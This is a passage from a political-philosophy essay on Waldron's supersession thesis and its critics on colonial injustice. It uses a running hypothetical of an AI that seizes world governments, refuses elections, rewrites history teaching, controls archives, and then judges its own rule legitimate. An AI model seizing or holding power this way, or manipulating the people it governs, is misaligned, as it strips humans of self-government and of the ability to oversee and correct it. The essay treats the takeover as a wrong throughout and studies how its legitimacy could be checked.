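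Hume added that Europeans' superiority over the Indians had tempted them to imagine that they stood in this position, and to throw off every restraint of justice and even of humanity. His word "imagine" suggests that he thought they were wrong about how weak the Indians were. Many people would say instead that the Europeans were wrong to think weakness mattered, because the Indians would have had the same rights even if they had been completely defenceless. The third waterhole story relies on that thought. The infants cannot resist anybody, but Waldron still treats their share of the water as a matter of justice, whereas Hume could offer them only kindness. Anyone who accepts Waldron's view of the infants has to give up the idea that claims of justice depend on the strength to defend them. In that case, the AI's strength in year 80 cannot have cancelled its subjects' claim to govern themselves.

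## The objection that the wrong is still going on

Waldron treats an injustice as a past event, after which circumstances change. Several of his critics think this misdescribes colonial rule. In their view, settlers and their governments kept taking land and power, so there is no past injustice for later events to supersede.

To show that the wrong is still going on, a critic must do more than point out that the takers still hold what they took. After the drought, the Fs drink at the Gs' waterhole just as they did on the day they invaded, but if Waldron is right, doing so is no longer wrong. Saying that people still lack their land therefore only restates the disagreement. The critic must show that somebody is treating those people unjustly by the standards that apply today, and Waldron's critics offer different accounts of that injustice.

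### Fresh decisions by living officials

In *Against Supersession*, Sanderson traces Waldron's mistakes partly to his failure to see that governments are still wronging Indigenous people. One example is a 2005 ruling in which the Supreme Court of Canada rejected Mi'kmaq claims to own land where they had been logging. On Sanderson's reading, the Chief Justice followed John Locke in holding that a people could earn the right to hunt deer somewhere by hunting there, but could not own the land without ploughing or fencing it. The Mi'kmaq had their own ways of showing who held what. Sanderson suspects that the court simply preferred its own society's ways, since a paper deed is also just a sign of ownership that one society has agreed to recognise. Even where Canadian courts do accept Aboriginal title, its holders can give the land up only to the Crown, and governments may override the title if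 they can justify doing so.

In a later article, *Redressing the Right Wrong*, Sanderson says that people talk too much about land. Settler governments stole it wholesale, but Sanderson thinks the greatest wrong has been the suppression, past and present, of institutions that affirm Indigenous values and identities. Redress would mean giving Indigenous communities back institutions that affirm those old values, in modern form. This is much closer to popular-sovereignty reversion than to regime reversion.

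One could test this claim by asking what a community wants to run for itself, such as a court or a child-welfare agency, and checking whether the state forbids, underfunds or overrules it. Evidence of crimes from 1880 would neither confirm nor refute the claim.

Waldron's answer to evidence of this kind is that if the injustice continues, supersession has not occurred in that case, but it could still occur in others. This is logically correct, but Sanderson's shift from land to institutions makes supersession much harder to establish, because scarcity explains so little about institutions. Millions of newcomers need somewhere to live, which may limit how much land can be returned, but they don't need the Cree to go without courts.

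### An invasion that never ended

Patrick Wolfe, a scholar of settler colonialism, wrote in 2006 that "invasion is a structure not an event". Settlers come to stay, and Wolfe thought that the society they build on the taken land is organised around eliminating the native. Elimination can mean killing people, but it also includes removal and assimilation, which can end their existence as a native people even if everyone survives. The essay *A Structure, Not an Event* warns that scholars who quote Wolfe and ignore Indigenous thought risk another kind of elimination.

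The philosopher Esme Murdock uses this theory, together with the work of Indigenous political theorists, to argue that the injustice of settler colonialism is still going on. She says many institutions in the United States fail Indigenous and Black people because they grew out of institutions founded to oppress them. For example, she traces the origins of the police to slave patrols.

An institution's origins alone prove little about its present function, since many universities began by training clergymen and now mostly train people for other professions. Murdock's claim needs evidence that the old function has survived changes of method. Such evidence might show that a government that stopped removing people by force then took their children to boarding schools, and that it kept control of the land after closing the schools. The claim also has to allow that some reform would end the invasion,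 or no evidence could bear on it. The Indigenous scholar Taiaiake Alfred does set conditions for genuine reconciliation in Canada. As Waligore reports in *Redress for Colonial Injustice*, Canada would have to recognise Indigenous self-determination, honour the treaties and return enough land for economic self-sufficiency.

Waldron concedes that Murdock may be right about the facts. Continuing injustice may mean that the present state cannot do its job properly, which bears on whether supersession has occurred. But he denies that it counts against the thesis itself.

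This answers only part of what Murdock says. She also argues that the thesis relies on "Eurowestern" ideas about time and helps confine Indigenous nations to a past that nobody can recover. In the waterhole example, the wrong is easy to tell from the later change because the invasion and the drought are separate events. But the changes Waldron lists in New Zealand are a larger population, cities and European farming. If Wolfe is right, the invasion consisted of those changes, so Waldron would be citing the wrong itself as the later events that superseded it.

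Waldron could reply that a child born in one of those cities needs a home, whether one calls the city a circumstance or part of the crime. Murdock can't do without a before and after either, since a wrong that continues has to continue through time. So her objection doesn't seem to refute the bare claim that supersession is possible. It does damage the way Waldron applies it. By treating her evidence as one more input to his test, he keeps for himself the decision about what counts as the wrong and what counts as a mere circumstance, which is the very thing she disputes. (Gordon Christie has a related complaint about whose idea of justice the test assumes.)

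An AI takeover raises the same difficulty. The closed schools of public administration and the merged power grids look like changes that came after the seizure, but they could equally be how the AI completed it. If so, the AI can hardly cite them as new circumstances that supersede the wrong.

### Injustices that survive reform

The political theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev (2007), in *From Historical to Enduring Injustice*, begins with a weakness in the case for reparations. Advocates of reparations mostly discuss Native Americans and African Americans, who still suffer injustice, so a sceptic can say that only the present injustice matters. It is less clear what the advocates would say about Chinese Americans. Their ancestors faced lynchings and mass expulsions in the 1870s and 1880s, but Spinner-Halev thinks Chinese Americans today generally no longer suffer from those injustices.

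He proposes focusing on enduring injustice, which has roots in the past and continues today. He distinguishes it from enduring harm, where people live under just conditions but are still affronted that others deny what happened. He uses history mainly to find out why an injustice persists, which he thinks matters more than tracing who caused it.

A review of his 2012 book, *Enduring Injustice*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out his tests for an enduring injustice. It must have lasted at least two generations, must have resisted the usual liberal remedies, and must be likely to continue unless policies or attitudes change. Remedies such as equal rights and fair opportunities don't help much if people have lost sacred land or distrust the state that offers the remedy. The relevant evidence is therefore what happened after reform. If a group has had equal rights for fifty years and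 its members still feel that strangers rule them, that counts in favour of calling the injustice enduring.

Waldron's reply applies here almost by definition, because an enduring injustice is one that nothing has fully superseded. Spinner-Halev also accuses him of treating supersession as all or nothing, but Waldron accepts that it comes in degrees. For example, a tribe might lose its claim to a crowded valley but keep its claim to the sacred mountain above it.

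Spinner-Halev also says that a group without a collective narrative cannot suffer an enduring injustice, and he excludes women and workers partly for this reason. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that liberal reforms have failed women and workers too. An AI takeover would make the problem with this test worse. If the AI wrote the history lessons so skilfully that by year 80 nobody thought of humanity as a people that had once governed itself, there would be no enduring injustice under this test. It would be better to treat a shared story as evidence of an injustice than as a condition for one.

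### Institutions that reproduce the wrong

The political theorists Iris Marion Young and Catherine Lu focus less on wrongdoers than on social structures. Lu uses the term "structural injustice" for the institutions, norms, practices and material conditions that help produce objectionable social positions or outcomes. Waligore gives an example from the United States, where the Supreme Court held in 1978 that tribal governments had no inherent jurisdiction over crimes that non-Indians commit on reservations. Such crimes then went largely unpunished, which gave outsiders an incentive to commit them. Native American women suffer sexual violence at about two and a half times the rate of other women. Congress later gave tribes limited jurisdiction over domestic and dating violence.

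Young held that everyone who takes part in an unjust structure shares a responsibility to reform it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. Lu agrees, and adds that people who neglect this responsibility can owe compensation to the victims. As a review of Lu's book in La Vie des idées explains, this avoids the difficulty of holding living people responsible for what the dead did. Young also thought that an injustice with old roots deserves more urgent attention than a similar one without them, but Lu thinks it may need a special remedy and doesn't automatically come first.

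Blomfield (2021) contrasts Alasia Nuti's view with the common one that old injustices call for reparations when they have caused present inequality. Nuti thinks that some injustices are never wholly past, because societies keep reproducing them by new means. Slaveholders controlled Black women's reproduction by force. Nuti argues that in the 1990s welfare reform, the war on drugs and the distribution of dangerous contraceptives through Medicaid, none of which existed under slavery, continued to violate Black women's reproductive rights. In Nuti's view, a state that has existed throughout builds up a "structural debt" for what it did and failed to do, and still owes that debt after it begins to reform.

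To support Lu's or Young's account, one has to identify a rule or practice that puts people at a disadvantage and show that it still operates. Nuti's account also requires a series of such rules or practices linking the old injustice to the new one. A gap in income or health isn't enough for any of these accounts, since it may have some other cause.

Waldron can again say that where such structures persist, supersession hasn't occurred. Lu's view is closer to his than it may appear. She holds that historic injustices stop justifying special reparative measures, with few exceptions, once they no longer contribute to oppression or unjustified disadvantage. Like Waldron, she makes the force of an old wrong depend on present circumstances, but the change that matters to her is the removal of injustice rather than the arrival of a new need. Waligore thinks this ends reparative claims too soon.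 Suppose Black South Africans no longer suffered any structural disadvantage, but white Afrikaners still held a great deal of land their ancestors had stolen. There could still be a reason to take some of it back.

In *A troubled inheritance*, Garner and Godman (2024) raise a different worry. They imagine a colonial empire that wipes out a small Pacific nation and thereby impoverishes the nation's trading partners. If only present effects matter, the empire's successors should be concerned about the trading partners and forget the genocide. This is a good reason not to reduce every historical wrong to a present structure, but it doesn't affect the claim that some wrongs continue as present structures.

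### Whether the wrongdoer is still there

In most colonial cases the original wrongdoers are dead and their successors are innocent. According to an Oxford University Press summary for students, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues that reparation is defensible only if one can identify both who is entitled to it and who is liable to pay. He thinks this is rarely possible.

A common reply is that states outlive their officials. Garner and Godman give the example of the Sámi, whom several Nordic states drove from their land and subjected to humiliating "racial hygiene" studies. The Swedish state still exists, so it can still owe the Sámi something, and its citizens can help pay without being guilty of anything. But this reply fails when the wrong is older than the state. The United States did not exist in 1621, so it cannot be liable as a state for what colonists did then.

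After an AI takeover, it may be hard to identify who is liable, even though the system that seized power may still be ruling, because an AI can change more thoroughly than a state. Suppose the AI retrains itself every year, altering its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. By year 80, every one of the original numbers may have changed. The AI may also run as thousands of copies.

In his discussion of states as group agents, Spinner-Halev says that Indigenous peoples may see the colonial state as the same one that wronged their ancestors, even if none of its original officials survive, because it has gone on breaking treaties and serving them badly. By analogy, an AI that keeps the old system's office and records and still refuses elections is the same ruler for most purposes, no matter how many of its weights have changed.

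Conduct can't be the whole test, or a wrongdoer could escape its debts by reforming. West Germany repudiated almost everything the Nazi state had stood for, but still agreed in 1952 to pay Israel three billion marks. Similarly, a retrained AI that sincerely regretted the seizure would still have debts to its victims.

Copies are more puzzling. A copy made before year 0 and left in storage has seized nothing, even if it would have done the same. A copy made in year 10 that remembers taking power and goes on using it is different, because otherwise the AI could cancel what it owed whenever it liked by copying itself and deleting the original. American courts face a similar problem with companies. A firm that buys another firm's assets does not usually take on its debts, but courts make an exception if the buyer is merely the seller under a new name.

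How much identity matters depends on the kind of repair. An apology has to come from the wrongdoer or from someone who can speak for it. As Waligore puts it, if Tom steals Jerry's bike, Tom returning it means something different from Bob giving Jerry a bike. Restitution doesn't have to come from the wrongdoer. *Against Supersession* mentions a Matisse from Paul Rosenberg's collection in pre-war France that was stolen by the Nazis and ended up in the Seattle Art Museum. The museum returned it to the family in 1999, though it had played no part in the theft. A new AI that inherited the world's governments would likewise hold something that belonged to other people, whether or not it was to blame.

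### Three versions of year 80

Suppose first that the same system still rules. Sanderson's argument fits this case very well. Mara asks for a vote in year 38 and the AI refuses, and it refuses her again every year until she is sixty. Each refusal is a new act by the original wrongdoer, and unlike the Fs' drinking, it doesn't meet anybody's need. Waldron himself would treat each recurrence of a wrong as a separate charge.

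Wolfe's account fits the example less well, because settlers wanted the land and so had a reason to get rid of the people on it, while the AI has no such reason. But it might assimilate them. An AI that brought up three generations to think of government as a service they receive would have ended humanity as a self-governing people, even though everyone was alive and well. Spinner-Halev's concept fits worst. He developed it for injustices that equal rights fail to cure, and nobody in the example has tried equal rights.

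Now suppose the ruler is the successor model that took over every ministry in year 40 and kept the same rules. The people of year 80 still have no vote, and the new model is the one refusing it, though someone who looks only for the culprit of year 0 may conclude that the wrong ended with the old system. On Young's view, the new model is responsible for changing the arrangements it runs, and on Lu's it may owe people something for having failed to change them. Nuti's structural debt would grow from year 40 at the latest. Whether the new model also takes over its predecessor's forty years of debt depends on how separate the two are. There is a strong case that it does if the old AI designed it to carry on the same policy and left it everything.

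Finally, suppose that the AI returned power in year 60. In year 80, elected governments are in charge, but families that helped the AI govern own much of the best land, and the regions that resisted in year 0 have the worst schools. Restitution has already ended the loss of self-government, so there is no continuing loss left to supersede. Whether the takeover still wrongs people depends on what sustains the inequality. If the schools are poor because governments still use a funding formula that the AI wrote to punish resistance, the link to the takeover is plain, and changing the formula would show how much of the gap it explains. If governments scrapped the formula long ago and the regions are poor because a mine closed in year 70, the takeover is not the reason for their poverty, though that poverty may well be unjust.

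Spinner-Halev's idea is more useful here than in the other two versions. People in those regions have had equal votes for twenty years but may still distrust a ministry that the AI built. Control of the schools might help them more than a bigger school budget.

Lu and Waligore would disagree about when special measures should end. Lu would see little reason to continue them once children from those regions did as well as everyone else. Waligore would still ask about the land, particularly if the AI had given it to its helpers as a reward and meant their children to keep it. Waldron's thesis could then apply to some of the land. If flood refugees with nowhere else to go now live on one of the estates, their need may defeat the old owners' claim to that estate, but it would not help a wealthy family keep the property next door.

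## Who may judge that the injustice has been superseded

Somebody has to decide which changes matter, and by what standard, to conclude that the flood refugees may stay on the estate but the wealthy family may not keep its land. In colonial cases, the people deciding have mostly been judges, officials and scholars from the society that took the land, and after an AI takeover the AI itself might decide.

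Courts have already reasoned in roughly Waldron's way. *Article on the Treaty of Waitangi* (2007), a post on the Indigenous law blog Turtle Talk, compares his views on treaties with two American rulings. In *State v. Elliott* (1992), Vermont's Supreme Court held that the "increasing weight of history" had ended the Abenaki people's title to their land. In *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005), the Oneida had bought back land inside their old reservation and argued that the city could not tax it. The US Supreme Court disagreed, citing two centuries of non-Indian government and the tribe's long delay in suing to regain control. But federal courts had not accepted until 1974 that they could hear the Oneida's land claims, so the judges blamed the tribe for a delay that courts had partly caused.

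### Christie on British Columbia

Christie, who is Inuvialuit (the Inuvialuit are one of the Inuit peoples of the western Arctic), declines to argue about whether any particular injustice has been superseded. He compares that debate to a rabbit hole, because anyone who joins it has to accept its starting assumptions. He asks instead what people accomplish by making such arguments.

Every society, he says, develops its own understanding of law, rights and justice. Waldron assumes one such understanding from the start. When he calls the taking of Indigenous land unjust, he relies on the ideas that people come to own land by working it or making it part of their lives, and that land normally changes hands only by consent. He then considers how far population growth and other changes have weakened a claim based on those ideas. He doesn't ask how the people who lost the land understood their tie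 to it, how they thought such a tie could change, or which later events they would consider relevant.

Christie applies this to British Columbia, where colonial governments signed few treaties and Indigenous peoples never ceded most of the land. For more than a century, Canadian law denied that they had any substantial right to it. In *Delgamuukw* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada defined Aboriginal title as a right to the exclusive use and occupation of land, and said it had existed since the Crown asserted sovereignty, usually dated to 1846 in British Columbia. A believer in supersession might worry that the judges had revived an old right without noticing how much had changed.

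Christie thinks this worry is misplaced. By 2019 Indigenous peoples held only one piece of land in Canada under proven Aboriginal title, and the Tsilhqot'in had spent tens of millions of dollars on the case that established it. The court also listed "the settlement of foreign populations" among the purposes that could justify overriding the title.

His deeper complaint is that to claim anything, an Indigenous people must describe its relation to the land as a property right that Canadian judges designed, and then prove it to those judges. This reduces many different bodies of Indigenous law to a single Canadian legal instrument, and it turns a people with its own authority into a stakeholder whose interests the state balances against others. He thinks scholars on both sides of the supersession debate contribute to this, intentionally or not, by treating the settlers' ideas of justice as the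 only ones available. In his view, this displaces Indigenous law and morality.

Some of his evidence is out of date. In 2024 British Columbia recognised Haida title throughout the islands of Haida Gwaii, and in 2025 a trial judge declared that the Cowichan hold title to land near Vancouver, some of it privately owned. Title now threatens other people's interests more than it did when he wrote. But his deeper complaint still applies, because the Cowichan won in a Canadian court under the Canadian test.

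Christie concludes that nobody should apply the thesis between peoples who don't share an understanding of law and justice. This seems too strict, because two peoples who disagree about justice still have to decide who may use a river next year. If neither may judge without the other's agreement, whoever controls the river now will keep control of it.

The rule has the opposite problem after an AI takeover. He allows that talk of supersession may be useful where everyone concerned shares the same horizon, meaning the same range of possible ideas about law and morals. By year 80, an AI might have taught everyone its own idea of justice, which would fully meet this condition. So it must also matter how people came to share the idea.

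### Ties to land that are not ownership

Christie stresses that Indigenous societies differ, and cites Nuu-chah-nulth, Blackfoot and Secwépemc accounts, among others. But he finds in many of these societies the idea that people are bound by responsibilities to each other and to everything around them. On this view, all the parts of nature that make human life possible have value, and that value does not depend mainly on individual choice.

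If a people's tie to a river is a duty to look after the water and the salmon, moving to a city need not weaken it, just as forty years of forced separation from your parents would not end your duty to care for them. Waldron, by contrast, thinks a family's claim to land weakens as it builds a life elsewhere. If the new owners dam the river and the salmon decline, the duty becomes more urgent, so the urban growth and intensive farming that Waldron cites in favour of supersession could strengthen the original claim. The duty gives the people who lost the river a strong reason to want authority over it, but it does not settle who may live beside it, because newcomers would still need homes.

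In his 2022 reply, Waldron conceded that his account was thin on this point and that Indigenous understandings of the tie between land and people should complement it. This may not satisfy Christie, because a court that adds the duty to the river to its considerations still decides how much that duty weighs. Murdock objected to something similar in Waldron's treatment of continuing injustice.

The AI could make a similar mistake about self-government by asking only whether people still need their votes. Some citizens think of governing as a duty they owe to each other and to their descendants, and being given good hospitals would not release them from it.

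### Whose expectations count

Waldron's argument about sovereignty relies on what people now expect a state to do. In colonial countries, people formed those expectations under institutions that the colonised had little freedom to shape. Canada's parliament created unemployment insurance in 1940 and family allowances in 1944, but it did not give all First Nations people an unconditional federal vote until 1960. From 1927 to 1951 it was also an offence to raise money for a First Nation's legal claim without the government's permission. Indigenous people therefore had little say in what a modern state should do and little chance to show that their own institutions could do it, so it is hardly fair to judge those institutions by the resulting expectations.

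Some of the expectations are still sound. A Cree mother expects a hospital to treat her sick child, and the fact that her grandparents couldn't vote doesn't make this less reasonable. The objection has more force against the assumption that the hospital must answer to a ministry in the provincial capital. One way to tell which expectations are sound is to ask her community now, and to let it run the hospital differently if it wants to.

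Allard Tremblay and Coburn (2024), in *Reviewer 2 must be stopped*, argue that universities in the English-speaking settler states have a disproportionate influence on what counts as knowledge, and that peer reviewers in political science routinely help keep Indigenous thought at the margins. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a reviewer who has read only one tradition can sincerely think that a paper from another has ignored the important literature.

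An AI could have far more influence, since it might write the syllabus, train the teachers and review the papers. By year 80 people may have learned from the AI to expect a new vaccine within days and a court ruling within the hour, which no human government could deliver.

### Using the ruler's own principles

The political scientist Burke Hendrix accepts that supersession is possible in principle, but he doubts that this should count for much against Indigenous claims. In countries like Canada, a family can keep a house inherited from its great-grandparents, however many other people are homeless. A buyer needs the family's consent, and the family's title doesn't weaken with time. Hendrix thinks that Indigenous peoples who ask for land on the same terms are mostly invoking principles that the society around them already applies to everyone else, even if they can sound like followers of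 Nozick.

He doesn't claim these principles are ideal. But they are unlikely to disappear, so some inequality in inherited property will remain, and egalitarians have to decide who should benefit from it. Hendrix thinks they should generally support Indigenous claims to property or compensation, and he briefly extends the argument to political authority. Waldron accepts that Indigenous peoples often have little choice but to argue this way.

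In *Historical Injustice, Rawlsian Egalitarianism, and Political Contestation*, Hendrix (2014) had already doubted that an egalitarian society would solve the problem without attending to history. He argued that even under Rawls's principles, markets and the division of labour would probably preserve inherited classes and keep the heirs of old injustices disadvantaged. He thought existing programmes of compensation and Aboriginal self-government were a more promising place to start.

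In *Theft is property*, Robert Nichols discusses a worry about this strategy, that people who describe dispossession as theft reinforce the idea that land is property, which many of them want to challenge. He finds an answer to it in Indigenous thought and activism. On his account, colonisers turned land into property in the process of taking it. A people can therefore say that settlers dispossessed it without claiming to have owned the land in the settlers' sense.

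People could use Hendrix's argument against an AI that honours old claims when it loses nothing by doing so. Suppose its courts order the return of a painting in year 70 because someone stole it in year 10. People could then ask why the AI should keep the power it took in year 0, even if they don't think old titles must always be honoured. The AI could escape the charge of inconsistency by reviewing everyone's holdings according to present needs. Hendrix's argument would then no longer apply, because it depends on existing practices continuing. But the AI would have to review its own office on the same terms, and its eighty years in power would not count in its favour.

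### Three ways the AI's judgment could fail

If the AI announces in year 80 that its rule is no longer unjust, it is judging its own case, since it stays in office if people accept the verdict. It has also shaped the standard for that verdict by teaching three generations what to want from a government. And it holds the evidence about what happened in year 0 and how well its hospitals work.

Correcting one of these failures would leave the others in place. If the AI referred the question to a thousand citizens and promised to obey them, it would no longer be the judge, but the citizens would have learned in its schools what good government is and would be relying on its figures. If someone then found an archive the AI had not altered, the citizens could check the official history of the takeover, but they might still judge the takeover as the AI had taught them to. Even an AI that had left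 the schools and archives alone would be a poor judge of whether it should stay in power.

Colonial governments have failed in all three ways, but rarely so completely. Many colonised peoples kept their own languages and oral histories, and could sometimes find allies abroad. They could also usually follow the reasoning officials used against them. The AI's reasoning might be too complex for anyone to check, which Rost counts as a failure of legitimacy even in a system that people have authorized. If the AI ruled the whole world, people could not find allies abroad either.

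### What an acceptable judgment would need

People would need records that the AI did not control. In year 1, it could leave libraries and newspaper archives, with copies on paper, to institutions it didn't supervise. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. This would expose later tampering, unless the AI could break the mathematics behind the code, but it wouldn't prove that the file was originally accurate or complete. If the AI waited until year 80, it could not create independent records of year 0, and people would have to rely on whatever had survived outside its control, including diaries and family stories. Such evidence can be useful, and in *Delgamuukw* the judges held that courts must give oral histories due weight alongside documents.

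Critics would need protection too. The AI could refrain from punishing them, and after a few decades people would have some evidence of whether it had punished any. It would be harder to tell whether the AI was quietly deciding which critics anyone heard. It might also argue well enough to convince people of either answer, and then their agreement would be no evidence that it was right. It could promise to stay out of the debate about its own future, but people would have trouble confirming that it had kept the promise.

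The AI could readily accept a standard that people proposed, but people who grew up under the AI might not be able to accept one freely. They might do better to judge its rule by several standards, including some that the AI had no part in forming, such as the constitutions of year 0 and religious or Indigenous traditions that families had passed on outside its schools. They could add whatever standards people adopted after running their own schools for a generation. If the AI's rule met all of these standards, people's distrust of any one would matter less. But it would fail under most of the year 0 constitutions, which set out how a government may lawfully change hands.

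The AI would find it hardest to provide a judge it couldn't overrule. It could promise to obey a citizens' jury, but nobody could make it keep that promise. The best test would be whether it stepped down after the jury ruled against it. People can most safely trust a verdict in the AI's favour if the jury could have ruled against the AI and enforced the ruling. But a population with that much power over the AI would already have recovered much of what it lost in the takeover.

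### A biased judge can still be right

Waldron calls himself "a child of settlement" and has grown sceptical of what he calls the grievance industry. He admits that his background has influenced his views, but that doesn't make the supersession thesis false. Similarly, the Fs are badly placed to judge whether they may drink at the Gs' waterhole, but they are right to say they may if every other waterhole within reach is dry.

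English law recognises the difference. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a decree by the Lord Chancellor because he owned shares in the canal company that had won. Nobody supposed that the shares had influenced him, and the Lords then decided the merits in the company's favour.

So the objection about bias concerns who may rely on the thesis, not whether it is true. The law of treaties sets similar limits. A state can sometimes withdraw from a treaty because circumstances have fundamentally changed, a doctrine Waldron has discussed in connection with the Treaty of Waitangi. But under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state cannot rely on a change that resulted from its own breach. It must also notify the other parties and, if they object, seek a peaceful settlement, so it cannot settle the matter by its own declaration even if circumstances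 really have changed.

By the same reasoning, the AI could not rely on its own conclusion in year 80, but others might later reach the same conclusion. An elected assembly with open records could decide in year 100 that the AI's rule had stopped being unjust in year 60. The AI would have a further difficulty if it still defended the seizure, because Waldron offers the thesis only to people who acknowledge that the original act was unjust.

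Waldron's defenders can answer most worries about bias in this way, but Christie need not accept the answer, because it assumes there is a correct verdict for the biased judge to reach. If societies construct their own ideas of justice, as he thinks, a verdict may be correct by one society's standard and wrong by another's.

The answer also works less well for political power than for water. If the Fs correctly decide that they may drink, their decision does not wrong the Gs further. But the AI took people's right to decide how they are governed. If it decides for them that they no longer have a claim to that right, it is exercising the power in dispute, even if it decides correctly.

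## Which claims survive supersession

Suppose an elected assembly, working from open records, decides that the AI's rule stopped being unjust in year 40. Even on Waldron's view, the AI would still owe something for its earlier injustice. He has never thought that supersession cancels every claim, and in 2022 he set out more exactly which claims remain.

### What Waldron leaves standing

*Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* points out that Waldron aimed his 1992 essay at demands for "full and not merely symbolic reparation", meaning large transfers of land and wealth. He thought remembrance was extremely important, because a community knows itself partly through its history, so a false history hurts the living as well as insulting the dead. He also thought that a modest payment could be a good way to apologize, and compared it to a present for a friend you have stood up. The present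 doesn't give your friend the evening back, but the trouble you took over it shows that you mean the apology.

The AI could make a payment of this sort to everyone who lost a vote in year 0, without pretending the money matched the loss. It is less clear what would count as going to trouble when the ruler making the payment controls the world's economy.

In his 2022 reply to critics, Waldron went further, saying that changed circumstances can end a claim to restitution but not a claim to compensation for the wrong itself. In the waterhole story, the Fs owe the Gs damages for invading, as a trespasser might in court. If they don't pay, they owe more for the delay, like interest on a debt. The injustice also recurs for as long as they wrongly use the waterhole, and they owe something for each recurrence. When the drought comes, their drinking stops being wrong, so they owe nothing for drinking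 from then on. But they still owe everything that had built up by then, and the interest keeps running.

Waldron had not drawn these distinctions before, and Meyer and Waligore find it unclear how the symbolic payment from his 1992 paper fits in. That payment might be an earlier name for the damages, or the Fs might owe both. This matters to the Gs because damages could be much larger than a symbolic payment.

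### A ledger for the AI

Some invented numbers show how these debts add up in the running example. They illustrate the structure of Waldron's account and do not put a value on self-government.

Say that the seizure itself calls for damages of 500 units, and that each year without self-government adds another 100 at the end of the year. Unpaid debts grow by 2 percent a year. The AI pays nothing, and supersession comes in year 40. (There are good reasons to doubt that it would come at all, but the arithmetic needs a date.)

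By year 40 the yearly charges, with interest, come to 100 × (1.02⁴⁰ − 1) / 0.02, or about 6,040 units. No new charges arise after that, but forty more years of interest multiply the debt by 1.02⁴⁰, or about 2.21.

| Debt | Year 40 | Year 80 | Year 80, if interest earns no interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for the seizure | 1,100 | 2,440 | 1,300 |
| Forty years of deprivation | 6,040 | 13,340 | 8,760 |

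Without supersession, the AI would owe about 19,380 units for deprivation by year 80. Ending the injustice halfway through, at year 40, cuts that debt by less than a third. In year 41, interest on the existing debt is about 121 units, more than the yearly charge that has just stopped, so an AI that paid 100 units a year from then on would never clear the debt.

This partly answers the worry that Waldron's thesis rewards wrongdoers who hold out. Each year they wait adds to what they owe, and they still owe it after supersession. But this deters only wrongdoers who expect someone to enforce the debt, and nobody can enforce it against the AI in the example.

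Most of the debt in year 80 is interest, since the forty yearly charges add up to only 4,000 units. Senechal and Gotanda (2009) note that in real international disputes, too, the interest may be as large as the claim if the claim takes a long time to resolve. Lawyers disagree about whether interest should earn interest. According to *Compound Interest in International Disputes*, the traditional view is that international tribunals may award only simple interest. In a case between an American contractor and Iran, a US trial court suggested that customary international law forbids compound interest. The appeal court said this was wrong, but still declined to award the contractor compound interest.

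With simple interest, the AI would owe about a third less for deprivation in year 80. With interest compounded at 5 percent, it would owe about 85,000 units. So the principle that unpaid compensation earns interest does little to determine how much the AI would owe until someone can defend a rate.

The flat charge of 100 units also doesn't account for how victims respond to an injustice. In *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, David Miller considers when their response should affect how much compensation they get. Under the AI, one town might spend its years building clubs and cooperatives that its people run themselves, while another gives up on public life. By year 40, the second town would have lost more, partly through its own doing, but people who can never change their government have an understandable reason to lose interest in it.

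The ledger also shows who is owed the debt. Mara, who was born in year 20, would have got a vote in year 38, so she was deprived of it for only two years before supersession. Her parents, who were adults in year 0, were deprived of it for all forty. If a year counts equally for every adult, each of them is owed about thirty times as much for deprivation as she is. Most of what Mara could claim in year 80 is therefore inherited from her parents, whom the AI never paid.

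### Restitution and reparation

Waldron's critics had already urged him to separate these claims. Caleb Harrison argued in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, published the year before Waldron's reply, that Waldron treated restitution and reparation as the same thing.

Anyone with rightful title to a thing can demand restitution, even from an innocent holder. Harrison uses "reparation" for what a wrongdoer owes to the people injured by the wrong, which may include money, reforms or an apology. The idea comes from Locke, who thought that anyone injured by a wrong has a particular right to seek reparation from the person who committed it.

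The two claims often belong to different people or call for different things. If the Gs were about to sell their waterhole when the Fs took it, the Fs might owe the waterhole to the buyer and something to the Gs for the delay. If the Fs had taken oil and burned it, they could not return it but would still owe reparation. And if a third group drove the Fs out and compensated the Gs for their losses, the Fs would still owe the Gs something, because only the wrongdoer can make reparation.

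A drought can rule out restitution, since the Fs would die without the water, but hardly every form of reparation. Even if neither group has anything to spare, the Fs can still apologize. If they have a little more, they could pay into a fund for the Gs or reserve public offices for them.

Harrison also worries that if reparation is treated as a single package, people may abandon all of it when one part becomes impossible. Suppose full reparation requires an apology, institutional reform and a transfer of land, but transferring the land now would leave thousands of people homeless. The apology and the reform can still go ahead, and they may change attitudes enough to make the transfer possible later. Harrison admits that nobody can tell at the start whether the people who postpone the transfer intend to make it.

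An AI could likewise publish a truthful account of the takeover this year, reopen the schools of public administration next year, and hand over the power grids once there are engineers to run them. The need for electricity might justify delaying the handover of the grids, but it would not excuse silence about the takeover.

In 2022 Waldron limited supersession to claims for restitution, which conceded most of what Harrison wanted. Harrison adds, in a footnote that draws on Cara Nine, that even restitution is harder to block when what was taken is the right to make and enforce laws. Returning a farm may leave its occupants with nowhere to live, but a change in who makes the laws is unlikely to threaten anyone's survival. The same would be true of returning that right to humans after an AI takeover, as long as the AI kept running the hospitals.

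On Harrison's account, people whom a usurper treats well have little claim to reparation, because reparation requires an injury. Harrison says that if all the resources ran down, so that the Gs would have been poor anyway, Gs born afterward would have no claim. By the same test, people who grew rich under the AI would have no claim either, unless losing a say in government is itself an injury.

### Being wronged without being harmed

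Lambrecht keeps Harrison's distinction between restitution and reparation but bases reparation on the wrong instead of the injury. Lambrecht uses an example from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein to show that an act can wrong someone without injuring them. A man with no right to enter a house sleeps in the owner's bed while the owner is away. He does no damage, and the owner never finds out.

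Lambrecht grants that supersession may defeat claims to restitution, whether they rest on an injury or on a wrong. Claims to reparation can survive supersession on either basis, but those that rest on an injury also face the non-identity problem and a separate problem about causation when they are made generations later. Lambrecht concludes that only claims to reparation that rest on having been wronged can survive all three problems.

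It is hard to show that an old wrong caused a present injury, because so much happens over several generations that the injury might have come about anyway. Suppose people living 80 years after the takeover complain that it has left them unable to run a power grid. The AI can answer that elected governments would also have handed the grids over to machines. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, the takeover may not have caused their inability.

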